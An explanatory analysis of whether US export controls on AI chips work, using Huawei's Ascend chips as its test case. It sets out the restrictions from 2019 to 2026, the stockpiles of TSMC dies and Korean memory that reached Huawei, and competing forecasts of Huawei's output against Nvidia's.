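# Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence on whether US export controls work

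## What the export controls restrict and what it means for them to work

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted Chinese companies' purchases of advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American designers, and of the machines that make such chips. Since late 2024, it has also restricted purchases of the memory that goes into them. If the restrictions are having an effect, it should appear in how good Ascend chips are, how many Huawei can make, and what Chinese AI companies can do with them. Analysts have therefore treated Ascend as a test of the policy, but they have reached opposite conclusions. They disagree about some of the facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "work".

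### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei lay out a chip's circuits with electronic design automation software. American firms are the leading makers of this software. The engineers send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The wafer is then cut into individual pieces called dies. The dies that do the arithmetic are called logic dies.

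Finer printing puts more transistors on a die and cuts the power each one draws. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which the Dutch government has never licensed for China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and builds each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which few experts had thought possible. The repeated exposures add steps to production, and each added step increases the chance of ruining a die.

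A logic die also needs fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a common base and wires them together. Some chips fail during packaging, and the share that still work is called the packaging yield.

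Because a finished chip needs all of these inputs, the scarcest one sets the output. Huawei's 910C, for example, joins two dies of the class that its older 910B uses singly. For such a chip:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

In a hypothetical case where Huawei has one million good dies, uses two per chip, has plentiful memory and gets a packaging yield of 75%, it would produce 375,000 chips. If it had memory for only 200,000 packages, it would produce 150,000 chips and leave 600,000 dies unused. Huawei's shipments in a given year may also differ from what China could make that year, because Huawei can draw on stockpiles, meaning dies or memory that a company acquired before a restriction took effect or in breach of it and uses later.

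### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can also cover chips made abroad with American tools or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such tools, so BIS can restrict chips made in Taiwan and South Korea.

| Date | Measure | Where it acts |
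|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List, so that suppliers of US technology need a licence to sell to it | Design software, components |
| May to September 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's own designs; TSMC stops supplying it | Logic dies |
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China | Finished chips, logic dies |
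| October 2023 | New chip thresholds close a gap in the 2022 rule | Finished chips |
| December 2024 | Licences for advanced HBM bound for China | Memory |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Logic dies, packaging |
| May 2025 | BIS guidance on Ascend chips | Use of finished chips |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access through data centres in third countries | Rented computing power |

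The first version of the controls, issued in 2022, let many powerful chips through until the government revised it in October 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), by Gregory Allen of CSIS, explains how this happened. The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Officials expected that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits, and that Chinese customers would fall back on the V100, released in 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could alter a finished chip by blowing tiny electrical fuses, a feature meant for isolating manufacturing defects. Nvidia used these fuses to reduce the A100's interconnect speed without changing its processing power, and sold the result to China as the A800.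 The H800, a version of the newer H100, took only light re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the fix took until the following October. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though part of this was for chips with little use in AI.

The foundry rule of January 2025 followed the discovery of TSMC-made dies inside Huawei's chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies must now presume an advanced logic die is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. They can rebut this presumption only in certain ways, such as having a trusted packager confirm that the die has too few transistors to be an AI chip.

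The guidance of 13 May 2025 concerned Huawei's own products. BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were very probably made with American technology, and that nobody had obtained the licence this required. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that anyone, American or not, who uses, sells, finances or services these chips is therefore presumed to be violating US law. The presumption can be rebutted, though in practice that would be hard. In its press statement, BIS at first said outright that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US export controls. It soon replaced that sentence with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, but the guidance kept the presumption.

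On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips had still been able to pay for time on them at data centres in countries such as Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence when they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of a chip's computing power; about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already sell such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shopping and social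 media recommendation systems are exempt. BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Most relevant to Huawei, the rule removes some of the ways a foundry could overcome the January 2025 presumption when a chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country such as China.

More export controls may follow soon. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. An effort to add three such measures to the annual defence bill had begun by July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global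 supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Five claims inside one word

Someone who asserts that the controls work may be making any of these claims:

- Huawei's chips are worse than they would otherwise be. The evidence is in the silicon: how fine the printing is, how fast the memory, how much arithmetic the chip does for each watt.
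- Huawei makes fewer chips. This depends on dies, memory and yields, and a company could fail here with an excellent design.
- China has less aggregate compute, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. The total includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought or smuggled, as well as Huawei's.
- Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Compute affects this both through training, the building of a model, and through inference, the running of it for users. Talent, data and clever algorithms affect it too.
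- China becomes self-sufficient in AI chips later than it otherwise would.

Because the chips differ so much, analysts usually add up their compute in H100-equivalents: a chip's peak arithmetic performance divided by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, peaks at 148 trillion, or 0.15 of an H100. The measure is crude, partly because it ignores memory speed, which often limits inference. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35), so 0.15 considerably understates its value for inference. Peak figures also depend on the number format, so totals from different analysts are comparable only if they use the same one. Harithas, for example, credits each H100 with 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations per second, which is correct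 for 8-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros but is about four times the 16-bit figure.

The five claims are partly independent. Huawei could make few and poor chips while China's compute grew quickly on imports from Nvidia, and a lab could keep up on less compute by using it better. The last claim, that self-sufficiency comes later, can even conflict with the others. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, but *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips there. Whatever the reason for the halt, Chinese buyers lose compute just as they would under a tighter control, which supports the claim about aggregate compute. But *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes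 the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who expects companies that had planned to run models on the H200 to revise their plans and thinks a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. If Ma is right, the halt also counts against the last claim. The outlet, the *Global Times*, is Chinese state media and has an interest in the idea that American restrictions backfire. The mechanism is still plausible, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia bring Huawei revenue, and their engineers rewrite software for Ascend.

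### Two standards from CSIS

Allen and Harithas propose different definitions of success. In his CSIS paper, Allen writes that the United States must prevent both large-scale smuggling of AI chips and the emergence of a viable Chinese alternative to Nvidia and TSMC from Huawei and SMIC together. He expects both to be exceedingly difficult, and adds that export controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

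Allen wants the controls to prevent a viable alternative but thinks they can only delay one. Success by his standard is best read as a delay long enough to matter, so it depends on timing. He takes the Chinese side's dates seriously. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that his earlier worries about advanced chip production had eased, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70% across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Ren had every reason to sound confident, since he was reporting to his head of state. A larger difficulty is that "viable" depends on what the chip is for. A chip may serve well enough for inference inside China and still be a poor choice for training a leading model or for competing with Nvidia abroad, so two analysts who agree on every specification of the 910C can disagree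 about whether Allen's second condition has failed.

In the other CSIS paper, Harithas argues that focusing on chips is a mistake because export controls are aimed at advanced AI and restrict semiconductors only as a means to that end. He also sees the controls as only half of a strategy, the other half being to build up American compute. In his view, analysts who judge the controls by each new Chinese chip engage in "legibility theater", measuring what is easy to count. The November 2026 rule fits his account of the aim, because the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by the need to deny computing power for training or running advanced models with military and intelligence uses.

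Harithas argues that a country's total stock of AI chips is the wrong test of whether the controls work. He projected 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States at the end of 2025 and about 4.6 million in China: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million other Nvidia chips adapted for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million Ascends. The American lead is threefold in number and larger in performance. The Chinese total is best taken as a forecast, because it leaves out smuggled chips and assumed Nvidia deliveries that Washington interrupted in April 2025. The largest American training runs of the time used about 100,000 chips. With 4.6 million, China could assemble that many for a single laboratory, and perhaps the 300,000 to 500,000 that he expected the next runs to use. China's national deficit may therefore do nothing to hold back its best lab.

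He is more favourable to the controls in the longer run. If a single frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030, he argues, a patchwork of smuggled, adapted and domestic chips will no longer suffice. The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, and it weakens if training needs grow more slowly or algorithms improve faster than he supposes. He also says little about inference. Chips that Beijing concentrates in one laboratory are not serving users elsewhere, so concentration leaves fewer chips for inference even when the total is large enough to allow it.

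### The comparison nobody can make

All five claims compare the present with a world in which the controls never existed, and nobody can observe how Huawei would have done in that world. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in August 2019 with dies from TSMC. If it had remained a customer, it would presumably have moved to TSMC's newer processes, as Nvidia did, and its chips would now be better. But it might have sold fewer of them, because Chinese AI companies would have been free to buy Nvidia's best products, which have far more mature software. SMIC would also have had less reason to push its old machines to their limits, and China's chip industry would be weaker as a result.

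The controls also can't account for everything that has happened to Huawei since 2019. Beijing had set targets for domestic chip production in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, so some of Huawei's progress would have come anyway. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand worldwide, so Huawei would have had some of its trouble, such as waiting for HBM, even without restrictions.

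Analysts can't observe how Huawei would have done without the controls, so they use substitutes. One is to compare Huawei with Nvidia, which kept its access to TSMC, but Nvidia was well ahead before the controls began, so they can't explain the whole gap. Another is to project Huawei's earlier progress forward, but TSMC made only one generation of Huawei's large training chips before cutting the company off, which is too short a record to establish a trend.

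Evidence about the controls can also lag behind the rules themselves. Allen attributes much of the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, to H800 chips that were legal under the faulty October 2022 rule. On that view, R1 tested that rule and provides rather little evidence about the one that replaced it. Harithas adds that China has reason to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, and that the United States may learn of a major advance only one or two years later. He may well be right, but an analyst who explains every sign of Chinese weakness as concealment can no longer use Ascend to test whether the controls work.

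## What teardowns, stockpiles and chip counts show

Analysts can check two of the five claims by examining and counting Huawei's chips. These are the claims that the controls make the chips worse and that they reduce their number. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared the Ascend 910, from 2019, with its successor, the 910B, which first appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

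### What the redesign gained

CSET compared Huawei's 910 and 910B chips using Huawei's technical documentation and that of more than 20 server products. The best version of the 910 peaks at 320 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the best 910B at 400 trillion. CSET attributes 40 trillion of the difference to a faster clock and 20 trillion to a second vector unit in each core, which helps the matrix unit that does most of the AI work. The other 20 trillion arises because Huawei counted the vector units in the 910B's total but not in the 910's. Counted the same way, the 910 would reach 340 trillion, so the hardware improved by about 18%, compared with a rough tripling of performance between Nvidia's A100 and H100.

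The 910B is somewhat better than its peak arithmetic performance suggests, because it also has twice the 910's on-chip memory and faster HBM. But it has only 20 to 25 working cores, compared with the 910's 30 to 32. CSET suggested that either SMIC's process produced so many defective cores that Huawei had to switch some off, or Huawei designed a smaller die to fit more on each wafer. CSIS later put the 910B's die at about 666 square millimetres, nearly 50% larger than the 456 that CSET gives for the 910's main die, which counts against the second explanation. Having fewer cores may still have kept the die from growing further.

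CSET concluded that Huawei took at least two years to redesign the chip and move its manufacture to China, for marginal gains. It also concluded that the controls had "almost certainly slowed" the company. The two years run from 2020, when Huawei lost access to TSMC, to the 910B's first appearance in documents. The conclusion rests partly on the premise that SMIC made the 910B. CSET had no chip to test and took this premise from published reports.

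### TSMC dies and Korean memory

In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, had found a 910B die from TSMC in at least one of Huawei's AI accelerators. The Japan Times (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. Huawei replied that it had made nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The second statement is hard to believe, since Bloomberg also reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 910Bs the year before.

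A teardown can identify a foundry because each company's process leaves its own pattern of transistors and wires. It can't show when Huawei got the die or how many more there are. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities: Huawei was using up dies bought before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through others, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology very closely. Old stock was a reasonable guess, because Huawei had put a stockpiled TSMC processor in a laptop as late as 2023. Copying was less likely, because TechInsights had already examined Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and easily traced it to SMIC.

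Huawei got the TSMC-made chip in its Ascend 910B through a go-between. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that Sophgo had ordered a chip matching the one in the 910B, according to the Reuters sources cited in TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*.

A year later TechInsights also found logic dies made by TSMC in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). One sample contained Samsung memory and another contained SK Hynix memory, both of an older type called HBM2E. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business with companies on the US list, so the memory presumably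 also reached Huawei through intermediaries.

These findings don't affect CSET's measurements, because Huawei's specifications are the same whoever made the die. They do undermine the claim that Huawei had moved production to China by 2022. If Huawei still needed TSMC for much of its supply in 2024, moving large-scale production to China took well over two years, and CSET underestimated that part of the delay. But Huawei got the chips anyway, so its customers felt less of the delay than CSET's account implies. The findings also weaken CSET's inference that the missing cores reflect poor yields at SMIC, at least for the chips that TSMC made.

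Analysts have had to estimate the size of the stockpile because a handful of teardowns can't show what share of all Ascends contain foreign parts.

### From a small leak to the main source

Sophgo, which has links to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, bought dies from TSMC without disclosing that it would pass them to Huawei. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Sophgo bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024. The US government later sanctioned Sophgo. Sophgo could do this because a foundry could take its customer's description of a chip on trust. The rule of November 2026 ends this practice, as Morales (2026) explains in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

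SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, at first thought Huawei had obtained relatively few wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. Days after the first teardown became public, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put the number in the "thousands", compared with the tens of thousands it estimated SMIC was making. It still called this a huge failure of enforcement.

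The firm reversed its position within a year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and relied on this "die bank" through 2024 and 2025. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. Even if every die had been good, 2.9 million would have taken more than 36,000 wafers, so the leak was probably about ten times larger than "thousands" suggests.

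SemiAnalysis reached much the same conclusion in 2024 and 2025, that the controls were working and needed better enforcement. In 2024 it could point to SMIC's technological lag of about five years, and in 2025 to Huawei's dependence on foreign parts. Both arguments are reasonable, but the conclusion can't have rested heavily on where most of the dies came from, because it stayed much the same when that finding was reversed.

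Other estimates of the TSMC stock are similar. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In March 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, estimated close to 3 million. Nobody outside the companies has a full count. A price of $500 million for 2.9 million dies would come to about $170 each.

### The rush to buy memory

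Huawei built up its stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mostly by buying before US restrictions took effect. The American plan to restrict HBM leaked to the press in August 2024, and BIS announced the rule on 2 December, with full compliance due on 31 December. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement. Samsung had stock to sell because it had failed to get its HBM into the leading Western AI chips. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million stacks. Epoch AI starts from the same figure, so its agreement with SemiAnalysis is not independent confirmation. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had at least a year's supply, which is less precise but also suggests a large stockpile.

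Some memory also reached China after the rule. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, and believe this stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates such smuggling by treating unusual jumps in the distributors' monthly revenue as sales of restricted memory at $15 a gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative.

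### How many chips the stockpile could make

A 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. With 2.9 million dies, Huawei could assemble 1.45 million 910Cs. About 1.09 million of them would work at the 75% packaging yield that industry sources gave CSIS. CSIS's own lower figure of 2 million dies gives 750,000 working chips at the same yield.

For memory, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages survive:

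13 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 1.04 million chips

Patel and colleagues say the same 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, because they assume that Huawei gets all the stacks and loses none.

The totals of 1.09 million chips for the dies and 1.04 million for the memory aren't directly comparable, because they use different packaging yields. With an 80% yield for both, the dies suffice for 1.16 million chips and the memory for 1.04 million, so memory was the scarcer input even without counting any dies from SMIC. But this assumes Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks. If it got all of them, the dies would run out first.

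Huawei could not use either total for 910Cs alone, because it was also making 910Bs from the same stocks. A 910B uses one die and, in most versions, four memory stacks. Epoch AI subtracts the stacks used in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and 2025. Including packaging losses, these chips used about 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, leaving enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

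### Why counts for 2025 differ fourfold

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Other estimates are much higher. The bank Mizuho expected shipments of 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | What the number covers |
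|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | Chips Huawei could make |
| Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Units produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Units shipped, 653,000 of them 910Cs, with dies from TSMC and SMIC |
| Patel and colleagues | 1,175,000 | Units possible if memory were plentiful |

Where the dies came from could explain most of the gap. CSIS reported that SMIC was processing 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and getting about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each. At those rates, and with a quarter of packages failing, SMIC could supply 200,000 910Cs from about a seventh of its 7-nanometre wafers. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively small share because phone processors made better business sense. So 200,000 is a believable count of chips with Chinese-made dies, but it is probably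 far too low for everything Huawei shipped, and Patel and colleagues call it "significantly off the mark". Even CSIS's smaller estimate of the stockpile would be enough for several times as many chips, and TechInsights found stockpiled dies in 910Cs on the market.

Some figures for Huawei's output also count dies rather than finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives the company's 2026 production plan in dies, and includes dies already in inventory. The 805,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate contain about 1.46 million working dies, so a reader who mistakes dies for chips will nearly double Huawei's output. Chip counts also depend on the mix of models, because a 910C has twice the peak performance of a 910B. If all were 910Bs, 200,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, compared with about 160,000 if all were 910Cs. With SemiAnalysis's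 mix, the 805,000 chips equal roughly 590,000 H100s.

New capacity also takes months to add to shipments. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three at TSMC for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, a production line that opened in the summer of 2025 would add nothing to that year's shipments.

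About 800,000 seems the best of these estimates of total output, but it is less certain than the agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI warns in its notes on method that chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales and that its figures often carry significant uncertainty. SemiAnalysis is inconsistent about capacity. In the same article, it puts the most Huawei could have made with enough memory at 1,175,000 and expects SMIC alone to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

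### Failed enforcement or weak production

Commentators quickly drew opposite lessons from the first teardown. The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024) quotes an analyst who said it proved that American sanctions leak. Bloomberg took it as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips itself.

It is hard to dispute that enforcement failed for the dies. Huawei obtained millions of restricted parts from the world's leading foundry, and this came to light because a private company opened a chip. The case for failed enforcement is weaker for the memory. Most of those stacks left Korea before the rule applied, so stricter enforcement would not have stopped them. The problem was the timetable, which gave buyers four months' warning between the leak and the announcement, and another month before the rule took effect.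 Even so, any purchases Huawei made through shell companies may have been illegal, because it had been under sanctions since 2019.

Bloomberg's reading assumes that Huawei went to TSMC because SMIC could not supply it. But Huawei might have done so even with adequate domestic supply, since TSMC's dies may have been cheaper and better, and buying them left SMIC free to make Huawei's phone processors.

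SMIC's yields suggest that the supply was poor. CSIS's sources put the share of fully working Ascend dies at about 20%. They rejected the *Financial Times*'s figure of 40%, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance. Mizuho's estimate for the 910C was 30%. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so these yields are not as bad as they sound. Nvidia got only about 41.5% defect-free dies when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. But SMIC also had few wafers to work with, because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection.

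If SMIC could easily have made the dies Huawei got through Sophgo, the leak did the United States little harm, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis thought in 2024. The leak was a serious failure only if Huawei had no good substitute, and in that case the controls on chipmaking tools were having an effect. The argument that the stockpile proves the whole policy failed therefore depends on the tool controls having worked.

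The evidence of weakness may also be out of date, because Huawei acquired the dies before the end of 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that in early 2025 SMIC took over unused American tools from two other Chinese chipmakers and a Huawei plant, and expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that memory had replaced SMIC as the limit on Ascend production. TechInsights is less confident about SMIC. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), it reports that SMIC's newest process works for a phone processor but expects low yields on the much larger dies that AI chips need.

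Shipments up to the end of 2025 can't settle that disagreement, because Huawei could have made nearly all of those chips without dies from SMIC. SemiAnalysis counts about 1.3 million Ascends over 2024 and 2025. Allowing for packaging losses, they would have needed between 2.6 and 3 million dies, which is about the size of the TSMC stock. Patel and colleagues expected the imported memory to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by the middle of 2026, after which Huawei's output would depend much more on what China could make itself.

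## Forecasts of Huawei's output and the dispute over Nvidia sales

Huawei's stockpiles are running out, so its past shipments are a poor guide to what it can make next. Analysts forecast its aggregate compute, the number of chips times the performance of each, and compare it with Nvidia's. They agree that Huawei will stay far behind but disagree about which shortage limits its production. In Washington, supporters and opponents of selling Nvidia chips to China have both cited Huawei's prospects in their arguments.

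### Chips times performance

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined peak performance of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, compared with 0.59 for the average Ascend. Nvidia therefore produces roughly 25 times as much compute. If Huawei matched Nvidia's volume with its current chips, it would still produce only about a seventh as much.

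Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM | 0.5 |
| 910C | 430,000 | What remains of the foreign HBM, including some smuggled in 2025 | 0.8 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM | 0.5 |
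| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 0.5 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the smuggling figures are speculative. The total matches the shipments Huawei expects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Epoch AI, but a company's own target is weak confirmation.

### How the forecasts compare

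In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire took each chip's performance from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps and assumed how many chips each company would make. In his median scenario, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high scenario doubles both figures. He assumed Nvidia's production would grow by 50% a year from 4.5 million chips in 2025.

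McGuire's high scenario had Huawei making 800,000 Ascends in 2025. He called it very aggressive because that was double the highest public estimate he knew of, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier, so the scenario was about right for that year. The mistake does not change his conclusion, because even in the high scenario Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026.

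The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates China's total AI chip output at 1–4% of US output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Adamson, Khan and colleagues' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives this estimate, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats it.

| Forecast | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million Ascends in 2026 | Under 3% of Nvidia's compute, falling to 1% in 2027 |
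| McGuire, high | 2 million Ascends in 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress | China's own capacity for dies and HBM | 1–2% of US production in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | All sources of memory | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM only | About 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

IFP's figure is about half of Epoch AI's, mostly because of the stockpile. Epoch AI's numbers would give about 2% if Huawei had only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM and the 950PRs, whose memory could also be Chinese. IFP's forecast holds only if the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking equipment, and the same condition applies to the other forecasts. Because the forecasts all assume controls, they can't measure the controls' effect.

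Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its HBM lines from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI also considered a scenario where Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories that year. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and Huawei would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. For 2030, a rough and optimistic calculation gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

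The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory. Measured by total bandwidth, chips with Chinese HBM come to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Counting all 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 raises that year's figure to between 5% and 6%. Huawei's position therefore looks somewhat better, though still weak, for serving AI models to users.

### Memory or manufacturing

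McGuire mainly blames manufacturing. SMIC can't get beyond 7-nanometre technology without machines that the United States and its allies restrict. He also sees signs of trouble in Huawei's own roadmap, where the 950 has less processing power than the earlier 910C. He suggests TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier dies.

Epoch AI partly agrees. Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC loses fewer small dies to defects. But the 950 has roughly 40% less silicon than the 910C and roughly 40% less processing power, so its lower performance mostly reflects its smaller size. It also handles 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C does not support natively.

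Patel and colleagues think the shortage is in memory. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and a small share of those would yield more than a million Ascend dies. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is some evidence for their view, although negotiators also leave out requests they expect the other side to refuse.

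The most important export control depends on whether memory or dies limit Huawei's output. If memory is scarce, the controls that matter most are the HBM rule, enforcement against smuggling, and limits on the tools CXMT needs to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues complained in 2025 that CXMT was not even on the Entity List. If dies are scarce, controls on SMIC's lithography and etching machines matter most, and extra memory would help Huawei little.

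Patel and colleagues also estimated that without the memory shortage, Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026. That would equal about four million H100s, which implies that the shortage cuts Huawei's output by more than three-quarters. The estimate is one of the few attempts to quantify the effect of a control. It assumes that SMIC can make large dies in quantity, which TechInsights doubts. Even the equivalent of four million H100s would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's total.

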